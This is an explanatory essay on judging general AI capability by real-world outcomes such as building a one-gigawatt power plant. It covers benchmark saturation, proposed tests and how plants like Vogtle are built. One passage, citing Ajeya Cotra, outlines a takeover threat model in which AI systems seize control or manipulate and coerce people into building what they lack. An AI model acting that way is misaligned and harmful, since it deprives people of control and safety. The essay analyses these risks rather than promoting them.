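# Building a One-Gigawatt Power Plant as a Test of General AI Capability

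## What does it mean to test an AI by a real-world outcome?

Researchers mostly measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it a set of questions or puzzles and scoring its answers. Some people would rather judge AI by concrete results that anyone can inspect, such as a finished power plant. In its simplest form, the power-plant test requires only that one gigawatt of working generating capacity exists where there was none. The test is an illustration, and it has no organiser or rulebook. Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, describes a similar idea in a 2026 essay about physical-world goals, such as generating energy, that one could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether they had been achieved.

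A gigawatt is a billion watts of power, the rate at which energy flows. *How much is a gigawatt?* (Cook, 2025) estimates that an American home uses about 1,200 watts, so a gigawatt could power roughly 800,000 homes. A plant's nameplate capacity is the maximum power it is rated to deliver. The comparison with homes assumes that a plant always runs at this maximum; a solar farm with the same nameplate capacity would power far fewer. The test doesn't specify a technology. One typical nuclear reactor would be enough, according to *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (Mueller, 2021). *How Much Power is 1 Gigawatt?* (US Department of Energy, 2024) gives the equivalent as 294 average land-based wind turbines or nearly 1.9 million solar panels.

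### The basic terms

An outcome test requires only that a stated, externally checkable result exists in the world, regardless of how anyone reached it. Examples include a gigawatt of new generating capacity and a restaurant that opened in May and is still solvent at Christmas.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers run under controlled conditions. A well-known example is GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions.

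General capability means the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. It has two dimensions, breadth and skill, and a system can have one without the other. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd describes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as highly skilled at a single task, and the early language model GPT-2 as perhaps broad but weak. People usually call a system with enough of both "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), though they disagree about how much is enough.

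Autonomy is how far an AI system carries a task through without human decisions or labour. An AI has little autonomy if it drafts a permit application for an engineer to correct and file, and much more if it files the application itself, answers the regulator's queries and revises the design in response.

Uplift is how much better, faster or cheaper people do a task with AI than without it. If a planning team needs ten weeks for a grid study on its own and six with an AI assistant, the uplift is four weeks. Researchers already measure uplift. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points to studies of software developers' productivity by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A tool can provide a lot of uplift without any autonomy, as spreadsheets have by saving accountants an enormous amount of time.

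### How an outcome test differs from a benchmark

A benchmark fixes nearly everything about a task except the answer. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 game-like environments that a player must work out without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, so an AI that takes 100 moves where a person took 10 earns 1%. Every model on the official leaderboard receives the same opening instructions. The foundation also bars custom-built harnesses, which are software that people wrap around a model to help it with a particular kind of task, because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the harness designers'. This concern has some basis, since Anthropic's model Opus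 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on an environment the designers knew and 0% on one they did not.

An outcome test specifies the end state and little else. Whoever takes on the power plant may choose the site and the technology, and may start over after a failure. They may also hire a contractor, buy advice, or use any other help that the rules don't forbid. The test uses no scoring formula, and a grid operator reading a meter, a neighbour, or Cotra's alien can judge the result without knowing anything about AI.

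Some tests fall between benchmarks and real-world outcomes. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the human contestants. The problems were fixed, as in a benchmark, but a decades-old institution with no stake in measuring AI did the judging.

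Even on a benchmark, an AI's score can depend on what help the rules allow. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. An outcome test with no rules on help would allow a far wider range of assistance, including the labor of several thousand construction workers.

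### Why people look to outcomes

Real-world tests are of interest partly because AI benchmarks saturate quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference expected from chance. The index is 1 when the top five models tie, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and about 0.02 when it is two. The paper found saturation in 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined, with more saturation in older benchmarks.

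That count is less certain than it appears. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of 10,000 questions as though it had 100, so that a few giant benchmarks do not dominate the results. This also increases the estimated noise. When they used the full question counts, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band. Their finding that secret test questions do little to delay saturation is also based on limited evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their questions private. Still, there is little doubt about the general pattern, and a clear example of it occurred in 2026.

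When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, no frontier model reached 1%, while people had solved every environment. Semafor's headline was *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By July, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the record had risen from 7.8% to 30.2%. On September 3, less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter; on the standard setup it scored 62.7%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100%, also with an adapter. GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

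In April, when the gap between humans and machines on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was wide, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* cited that gap as proof that AGI had not arrived. By September the gap had closed on the adapter setup, and the foundation's position, as ASCII.jp relays it, was that saturating a limited test in closed environments does not prove AGI. The two positions are consistent, because failing at something people find easy can rule out general capability, but succeeding at it does not necessarily establish it. A benchmark of this kind can therefore only show that a machine lacks general capability, and after about six months ARC-AGI-3 had largely stopped doing so.

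A high benchmark score may partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and could have trained it on such puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 tied with two rivals, including one it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. This result is consistent with such training, although it cannot establish what data Anthropic used. A power plant is much harder to fake in this way because it has to deliver metered electricity to customers, who notice when the supply stops.

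Outcome tests also let people judge an AI without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. Todd compares four prominent definitions, which require matching the median skilled person on a wide range of non-physical tasks, matching people on ten cognitive abilities, equalling humans at nearly everything cognitive, or outperforming them at most economically valuable work. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. With so little agreement, claims about AGI are hard to contest. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI put himself at 70 to 80% of the way there, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia considered AGI already achieved. Under Huang's definition, AGI required only an AI agent that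 makes a briefly popular, billion-dollar app. But Huang also said that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building another Nvidia, a claim that people with quite different ideas about intelligence could check.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare AGI with the first atomic bomb in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The bomb's builders could be sure whether they had succeeded, because an explosion is easy to observe. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AGI has no such threshold. A working power station does have an observable threshold, though it is less dramatic than an explosion.

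The third attraction is that people want the result for its own sake. Tests of AI have often been stand-ins for something else. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* gives the examples of chess for thinking and the bar exam for practising law, and notes that both proved easier for machines than the thing they stood for. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, similarly told Scientific American that a machine that does well on a human exam may still be unable to do what a person with that score could do. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation is not a defect if a benchmark was valid, because it then means that the task is solved. A power plant meets that condition about as directly as any test could, because building it is the task itself.

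Building a plant takes years and a great deal of money, and the result is a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the test gives little indication of why. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, favours more end-to-end tasks with real consequences, but would keep reasoning benchmarks to help determine whether poor reasoning or something else caused an AI to fail at a large job.

### The test that people already pass

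The larger problem is that people routinely meet the condition of the power-plant test, and did so long before AI could help. CleanTechnica's *How Much Power Is 1 Gigawatt?* (2023) puts US capacity at the end of 2022 at about 144 gigawatts of wind and 110 of solar. The US Department of Energy put the totals a year later at 150.5 and 137.5, an increase of some 34 gigawatts. That increase includes plants of every size, so it does not mean 34 separate one-gigawatt stations, but the test as worded asks only for a gigawatt that was not there before. A new plant shows that someone can build power plants. Whether it is also evidence about AI depends on who did the work, which cannot be determined from the plant's output.

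A finished plant can come about in three ways, and it means something different in each.

For most of its history, the power industry has built plants without AI. Engineers design the plant, officials approve it, and crews build it, all using only ordinary software. A plant built this way doesn't test AI, but it provides the baseline of time, cost and labour needed to measure how much AI helps.

"People with AI" covers a wide range of arrangements. At one end, an AI office assistant summarises planning documents. At the other, an AI system chooses the site, designs the plant and schedules every delivery while people pour the concrete on its instructions, an arrangement known as directed labour. Both projects could produce identical plants, so judging whether the AI provided a large uplift or a trivial one requires evidence about the project as well as an inspection of the plant.

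AI without people means that AI systems and the machines they control take the plant from an empty site to working capacity, with no human decisions or labour. It is the only one of the three cases in which the finished plant alone would be evidence of what AI can do, and there are no examples of it. Cotra observes that in every major sector of the economy, removing the people would still cut output by 100%; without farmers, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle in the fields. The absence of a plant built this way does not always mean that AI cannot build one. In another essay for Planned Obsolescence, from January 2026, Cotra notes that people might keep building and maintaining power plants themselves even after AI systems could do the work by operating robots. The definition also has to account for supply chains, since a robot crew that installs solar panels made by human factory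 workers still relies on human labour.

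## Which outcomes have been proposed as tests, and why?

Researchers, company founders and forecasters have proposed many outcome tests besides the power plant. They range from making a cup of coffee to keeping civilization going after every human has died. They also differ in how much help the machine is allowed.

### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early leaders of AI, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes his definition. AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress towards passing is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson drew his examples from a public list called America's Job Bank. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence &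 Cognitive Science*, says the list had more than 1,500 jobs and shows a sample of 22. About half are physical jobs, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, and the others include paralegal and proofreader.

Nilsson reasoned that real human-level AI would necessarily mean that most paid tasks could be automated. He expected that colleagues might call the test far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs. He hoped for a single educable system that could learn any of them, but a high score doesn't require one, since a thousand narrow machines could also cover a large fraction of the list. The score also depends on how the list divides up work. A geographer counts for as much as a retail salesperson, although there are far more salespeople.

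Nilsson's definition doesn't specify an examiner, so there is no official score. OpenAI's definition of AGI sets a similar condition, requiring a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, did not meet it.

One small job proposed as a test is making coffee. People usually credit the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but he only said in an interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) turned his remark into a test with rules.

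The robot starts at the door of an ordinary home. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot must knock or ring, explain itself, wait for an invitation, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and will sometimes have to, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues note that the robot may have come to the wrong door, that there may be pets underfoot, and that it should know that a drip pot still works without its top while a percolator does not.

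They chose the task because nobody defines the problem for the robot in advance, whereas researchers usually do in narrower work on vision or planning. A ten-year-old could learn to do it in most homes with a week's practice. They also thought cheating would be extremely difficult, because programming the motions for every kitchen would cost more than building a robot that could learn household chores in general.

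At least two robots have since made coffee, though neither had to find its way into a stranger's kitchen, which made the task easier. In January 2024 the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot operating a Keurig machine after learning from video demonstrations. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh described a robotic arm that made coffee from verbal instructions and adapted when something unexpected happened.

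Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, has proposed a version of the employment test for work done at a computer, the "Turing-AGI Test" (*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng 2026). The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

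The test's contents are kept secret because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see. Ng also wanted to reward useful work rather than deception. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, imitating human typing errors was an important part of fooling the judges. He would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because he thinks hype about AGI is misleading students about what to study and chief executives about where to invest.

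Ng's test uses only a sample of the jobs that Nilsson's test covers, so its result depends more on luck. If an AI could do 70% of the jobs a judge might choose, and the judge chose at random, it would pass a single trial 70% of the time but five independent trials in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A few repetitions would therefore make the test much stricter.

### Making money

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes this "modern Turing test" from his book *The Coming Wave*. The AI must devise an original product, plan how to sell it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale. Suleyman objected that the original Turing test showed nothing about what a system could do or understand, or whether it could plan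 ahead.

Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, by about mid-2025. In January 2026, Cotra cited running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 could not yet do. A vending machine is a much easier business to run than the one Suleyman had in mind.

Money is an appealing pass condition because it is easy to count, but very different abilities can earn the same sum. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes him. That gain would be about 57,000-fold, and Suleyman's test requires only tenfold, but it would not pass because the AI did not have to design a product or find a manufacturer. It would show that the AI is extremely good at forecasting or at finding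 mispriced bets.

### Lists of tasks

Any single task may turn out to have a narrow solution, so one precaution is to require several unrelated tasks. Adams and colleagues warned that a developer could still get around this by writing a separate specialised program for each task and joining them with a simple switch.

A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus has a clause against this. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its criteria. A single system must do all of the following:

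- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and are actively trying to expose the machine;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, "autonomously" from instructions written for people.

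The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for instance, explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress on the car. This requirement excludes the crudest combinations of separate programs, but still allows a system trained on these four tasks and little else.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* combines two benchmarks, a conversation, and one physical outcome. A demonstration would settle the question, but so would a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, so nobody has to see the physical outcome. In March 2026 the question was still open, with an estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters.

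Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, used a longer list for a bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* names ten tasks. Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult: following a new film, answering questions about a new novel, writing an accurate short biography or obituary, and learning a new video game within hours. Two are things an expert might do: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limit of what people achieve: writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

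Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to break even. Both men have promised to donate their sums whoever wins, which lowers the stakes because the result only decides who picks the charity. They agree that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

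A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources. They suggest a limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A system could therefore get credit for a task that nobody had given it. This is sensible in a bet about capability, but it means that the bet is not strictly an outcome test, because the result need not exist. The two men also left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable progress in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

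Only three of the ten tasks, those about books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, must be done with "little or no human involvement". Brundage needs eight tasks to win, so at least one must come from these three, and the judges may have to decide how much editing of a novel counts as "little".

The bet has a year to run. At one stage, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor reviewed the tasks at the end of 2025 and thought AI could perhaps manage the one about novels, but not as many as four of the ten. That count is probably out of date, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply during 2026. ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to one part of the bet's video-game task, which is solving original puzzles in the world of a new game.

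Cotra's forecasts for 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, include outcomes from ordinary life. She was about 80% sure that by the end of the year an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from finding a date and sending the invitations to ordering enough food within the budget. She expected that AI would still be unable to organise a wedding for 100 guests, with its venue, caterers, photographers and seating chart. The AI is allowed to spend roughly what a person would charge for the same work. The two events involve similar steps, but the wedding has more of them and more people to negotiate with, so if an AI could organise the party but not the wedding, that result would show something about its limits.

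### Carrying on without people

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a much more demanding standard. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* quotes his definition of AGI as an AI powerful enough that, if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had been loaded into robotic bodies, it could continue civilization on its own. He meant to capture the change from a tool that constantly needs human input to a self-sufficient form of life. He admitted that this was very hard to measure.

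Cotra acknowledged the similarity when she defined her own milestone, self-sufficient AI, in January 2026. An AI population, which includes the AI systems and the physical infrastructure they need, such as chips, power plants and robots, is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human dropped dead. It would need to repair its buildings and power supply to keep running. To grow, it would eventually need to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new power sources for those chips.

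Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI partly because people have watered the older term down. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she describes a panel at a New York conference where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030, but eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they fell back on a milder idea of AGI, and some felt that it more or less existed already. It would be much harder to water down a milestone that requires AI to keep power stations running after everyone has died.

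Her other reason comes from her work on whether AI systems could take over the world. AIs that killed every human before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so this particular danger depends on the self-sufficiency that the milestone marks. Cotra says it is not safe to wait for that point. AI systems might take control while people still did essential physical work for them, or might manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked.

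Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability, since people might keep doing work that AI could take over. This is a drawback for judging capability alone, but Cotra counts it as an advantage. She expects companies to automate quickly once they can, so anyone who expects otherwise really disagrees with her about the future.

Nobody can run the test without a catastrophe, so people will have to argue about whether AI would pass. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, a few people still help with some tasks, and it isn't clear whether those people are replaceable. Smaller trials could provide some evidence. If machines built a power plant and maintained it for several years without human help, they would show that they could handle one part of the system, though not that they could make the chips the plant powers. Maintenance matters in such a trial because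 the simplest version of the one-gigawatt test ends as soon as the capacity exists, so it doesn't show whether machines can keep a plant running.

### Goals an alien could judge

The closest written idea to the power-plant test is in a later 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra discusses a stage she calls supremacy, at which removing people from a sector would raise its output, as it already would in chess. She argues that if AI reached this stage in producing AI itself, from mines and power plants to finished chips, it would have mastered so many physical skills that it would also beat people at practically any objectively measurable physical contest. She writes that humans would then be worse than useless at helping with goals such as "sending something to space, blowing something up, generating some energy", mining ore or terraforming a planet.

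The alien is meant to rule out goals that depend on human taste or custom. With the right instruments, an alien could check that a gigawatt of power was flowing. It couldn't judge whether a screenplay deserved an Oscar, and it would need a long explanation to understand why a figure in a bank's database meant that an AI had succeeded.

Cotra was describing what AI could do after it had overtaken people across a whole industry, where AI alone does better than AI with human help. She was not proposing a power plant as a test. The one-gigawatt test does not compare AI alone with AI helped by people, so a machine that built one plant, slowly and at ten times the usual cost, would pass it and still be far from supremacy.

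Comparing different physical goals requires a common scale. An AI can affect the world by persuading people, by using institutions such as markets and courts, or by using machines to move matter directly. Money is a reasonable measure of what it can do through markets, because prices put different goods and services on one scale and an AI with $10 million can hire more people and buy more equipment than one with $10,000.

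Wealth works as a test only where people are willing to sell. An AI with enough money can get a power plant by paying a construction firm, and its bank balance then measures its command over other people's labour. If the firm refuses, or the law forbids the contract, the AI cannot buy the plant. In Buterin's and Cotra's scenarios, nobody is left to pay, so an AI that could not do physical work would be helpless however rich it was.

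Direct physical action has no equally good measure. A useful one would have to cover everything from lifting a 100-gram ball by a metre to rearranging a star, and ignore whether the AI's aims were good or bad. Energy is the obvious candidate because it puts these actions on one scale, but it is a poor guide to difficulty. Lifting the ball takes about one joule, and a one-gigawatt plant at full power delivers a billion joules every second. Yet one match can start a forest fire that releases an enormous amount of energy, while etching a computer chip takes comparatively little and is among the hardest things people do. A gigawatt of capacity is a convenient target because an engineer can measure it, but it can't be converted into a general score for power over the physical world.

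### How the proposals compare

The table includes the one-gigawatt plant in its simplest form, for comparison.

| Proposal | Who can check it | Physical or digital | Human help | Single result or graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | No named examiner | Both | No rule | Graded, by fraction of jobs |
| Coffee test | The householder | Physical | Answers to questions, but no physical help | Single |
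| $100,000 to $1 million | Anyone who can see the accounts | Digital work leading to a physical product | Outside manufacturers make the product | Single |
| Turing-AGI Test | The judge who designs the work | Digital | Training and feedback from the judge; no rule on other help | Single |
| Metaculus question | The public, the developers or a committee | Three digital tasks and one physical | None in assembling the car beyond written instructions; no general rule | Single, with all four tasks required |
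| Ten-task bet | An agreed panel | Digital | "Little or no" involvement in three tasks; no rule for seven | Single, at eight out of ten |
| Party and wedding | The hosts and guests | Digital work leading to a physical event | Vendors supply the goods; no rule on other help | Two levels of difficulty |
| Buterin's AGI | Nobody, short of a catastrophe | Both | None | Single |
| Self-sufficient AI | Nobody, short of a catastrophe | Both | None after the people die; no limit before | Single |
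| Alien-judged goals | Anyone, including an alien | Physical | No rule; people would only get in the way | Comparison with and without people |
| One-gigawatt plant | A grid operator with a meter | Physical | No rule | Single |

Most of these proposals don't fully state what human help is allowed. In several of them, this matters little. Hidden human help is unlikely in a call-centre trial watched by a judge, and ten person-weeks of effort will not produce a Nobel-calibre discovery unless the AI does most of the thinking. The coffee test and the power plant test need an explicit rule because the householder could easily make the coffee and construction firms already know how to build a power plant.

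Building the plant would be quite a different test depending on which of the existing rules applied. Under the coffee rule, an AI could ask the landowner where the access road runs, but nobody could lift a solar panel for it. If it could pay for labour, as Suleyman's AI pays for manufacturing, it could hire a contractor for the entire job and might only have to raise the money and sign the contract.

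## What does it take to build a one-gigawatt power plant?

The company behind a power plant, known as the developer, has to find a site, raise money, obtain permits, arrange a connection to the grid and hire a contractor. Once the plant is built, somebody has to test it and take responsibility for running it. Many of these steps overlap, and the details differ between countries. Plant Vogtle in Georgia is one of the best-documented recent projects in the United States. The utility Georgia Power and three partners added two nuclear reactors there, Unit 3 in 2023 and Unit 4 in 2024.

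### Site and money

The developer first decides what to build and where. A gas plant needs a fuel supply, a solar farm needs a lot of open land, and any plant is cheaper to build near a road and a power line. Crews survey the land and test the ground, and the landowner signs a sale or a lease. Vogtle's owners built reactors of Westinghouse's AP1000 design beside two older reactors. *2024 Total Cost Projection of Next AP1000* (Shirvan, 2024) estimates that a fresh site would add at least $1,000 per kilowatt, or $1 billion per gigawatt.

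The developer must also settle who bears the loss if the project fails or runs over budget. In a private project, lenders and investors accept that risk. A regulated utility can instead ask its state for permission to charge customers. Georgia's Public Service Commission approved the new Vogtle reactors in 2009, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Vogtle Units 3 & 4 (VCM 23)* (2020). The commission did not decide how much customers would finally pay until January 2024, in an order under which Georgia Power agreed to seek no more than $7.562 billion for its share.

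Slow projects cost more because interest builds up before there is any electricity to sell. Shirvan assumes that a reactor's owners borrow half the money at 6.5% and raise the other half from investors who expect a 12.5% return. On those terms, financing adds 48% to the cost of construction.

### Permits

A developer generally needs land-use and environmental permits before construction can begin, and may need them from federal, state and local authorities. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), which argues for faster approvals because AI companies want more electricity, lists state and local zoning among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. This stage involves little physical work, mostly field surveys of things like wildlife and water. According to the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a full federal environmental impact statement, which only some projects need, takes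 about four years on average, and an Army Corps of Engineers permit near federal wetlands takes one and a half to two years. Developers can usually pursue these approvals at the same time.

A reactor also needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the older procedure, the NRC approved construction and operation separately. Vogtle's owners used a newer procedure that combines both approvals in a single licence. This removes a step, but it assumes that the design is complete before work starts, and any later change to the licensed design requires an amendment. Vogtle's design was incomplete, and its owners eventually requested more than 180 amendments, according to *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

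### Connecting to the grid

To connect a plant to the grid, the developer files a request with the local utility or grid operator and joins a queue. Engineers then study what new equipment the grid would need to carry the extra power (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Queued Up*, 2025). If the developer accepts the terms, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, and crews build the substation and any new lines.

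About 8,200 projects were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025, according to a later edition of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up*. The median project finished that year took over five years from request to operation. The wait may now be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at 4.8 years for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

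These medians include only the projects that survived. The American Public Power Association reports that of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. More than 40% withdraw even after signing an agreement.

### Design and procurement

Engineers choose the equipment, lay out the site and produce the drawings that crews build from. State law generally requires a licensed engineer to sign the important drawings, and for a reactor the NRC must also approve the design. Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP1000 in 2002 and received it in 2006, but the version that Vogtle's owners used dates from 2011.

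The developer then orders the equipment. The law doesn't require an official to approve the order, but a manufacturer has to accept it, and for gas turbines that has become a serious obstacle. A combined-cycle gas plant burns gas in one or more turbines and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. *5-year waits and rising costs* (Noble) reports that large gas turbines now take more than five years from order to delivery, and that a turbine ordered today would on average start running in 2031. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, August 2026) puts the combined backlog of three manufacturers at 220 gigawatts, with 116 for GE Vernova, 69 for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines.

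Every large plant also needs transformers, which change the voltage of its electricity to match the grid's, and circuit breakers, which cut the current when something goes wrong. Anthropic's 2025 report puts the wait for American-made ones at about three years.

### Construction

Building a solar farm means repeating a few simple jobs a great many times. Crews drive posts into the ground, mount the panels and wire them together. A gas plant has far fewer parts, but they are heavier and the crews need more specialised skills.

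To build a reactor at Vogtle, workers assembled huge prefabricated modules and lowered them by crane through the open top of the building. One weighed over 2.3 million pounds when lifted. The modules have to be installed in a strict order, so one late delivery can delay everything after it. Georgia Power's *Building Vogtle* reports over 7 million feet (more than 1,300 miles) of cable and over 9,000 construction workers on site at the peak.

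Adding workers did not always speed up construction. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that the contractor that took over the building work in January 2016 added about 1,300 workers, but that the state's monitors saw no increase in production.

Inspectors check the work as it proceeds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to spend 35,000 hours on direct inspection of each new reactor at Vogtle. By March 2023 its estimate was 42,400 hours for Unit 3 and 28,700 for Unit 4, a tiny amount compared with the builders' tens of millions of hours. But inspectors could stop the whole project by withholding approval. Vogtle's managers let thousands of inspection records pile up unfinished, and without them they couldn't show that the construction met federal safety rules. One state monitor told regulators that this had delayed the reactors by several months and added around $500 million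 to the cost, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

### Commissioning and handover

Engineers commission a plant by testing its parts before testing the whole. At Vogtle, they filled the reactor's cooling system with water under pressure to test the pipes and welds, first cold and then hot. They also turned the steam turbine slowly before any steam reached it. The NRC then had to find that the owners had built Unit 3 as the licence required. Bechtel (2022), the contractor that finished the project, says this was the last finding the operator needed before loading fuel.

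With the reactor running, operators performed a load rejection test, which checks that the plant stays safe if it suddenly loses its connection to the grid. They then reduced power for a final inspection before putting the unit into commercial operation, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Solar farms and gas plants go through shorter versions of this process, and every plant needs the grid operator's approval before it can supply power to the grid.

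When the contractor hands over the plant, its owner becomes responsible for keeping it running. At the two Vogtle reactors, this work provides about 800 permanent jobs, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

### Three plants compared

The table's gas, solar and standard nuclear costs come from *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), in which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates the cost and lead time of standard plants. These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant had been built in one night. The Vogtle costs come from Shirvan and are also overnight costs. The labour figures come from other sources and calculations.

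| | Combined-cycle gas | Solar | Nuclear (standard estimate) | Vogtle 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of plant | 1,227 MW | 150 MW | 2,156 MW | 2,234 MW |
| Overnight cost per gigawatt | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $8.3 billion | $11 billion as spent; $15 billion in 2024 dollars |
| Lead time without queues | 3 years | 2 years | 6 years | Not applicable |
| Decision to operation | 5 years or more with a new turbine order | About 5 years with the grid queue | No separate estimate | About 14 years for Unit 3, 15 for Unit 4 |
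| Labour per gigawatt | Under 20 million hours | Under 29 million hours | About 31 million hours | About 67 million hours |

The gas figure is probably too low for a plant ordered today. EIA raised its combined-cycle estimate by about 20% to reflect recent shortages, but BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that costs rose 49% between 2023 and 2025, according to Oil & Gas 360 (2026). *RECOST Q1 2026* (2026), by the consultancy E3, says there is currently no typical cost for a new American gas plant.

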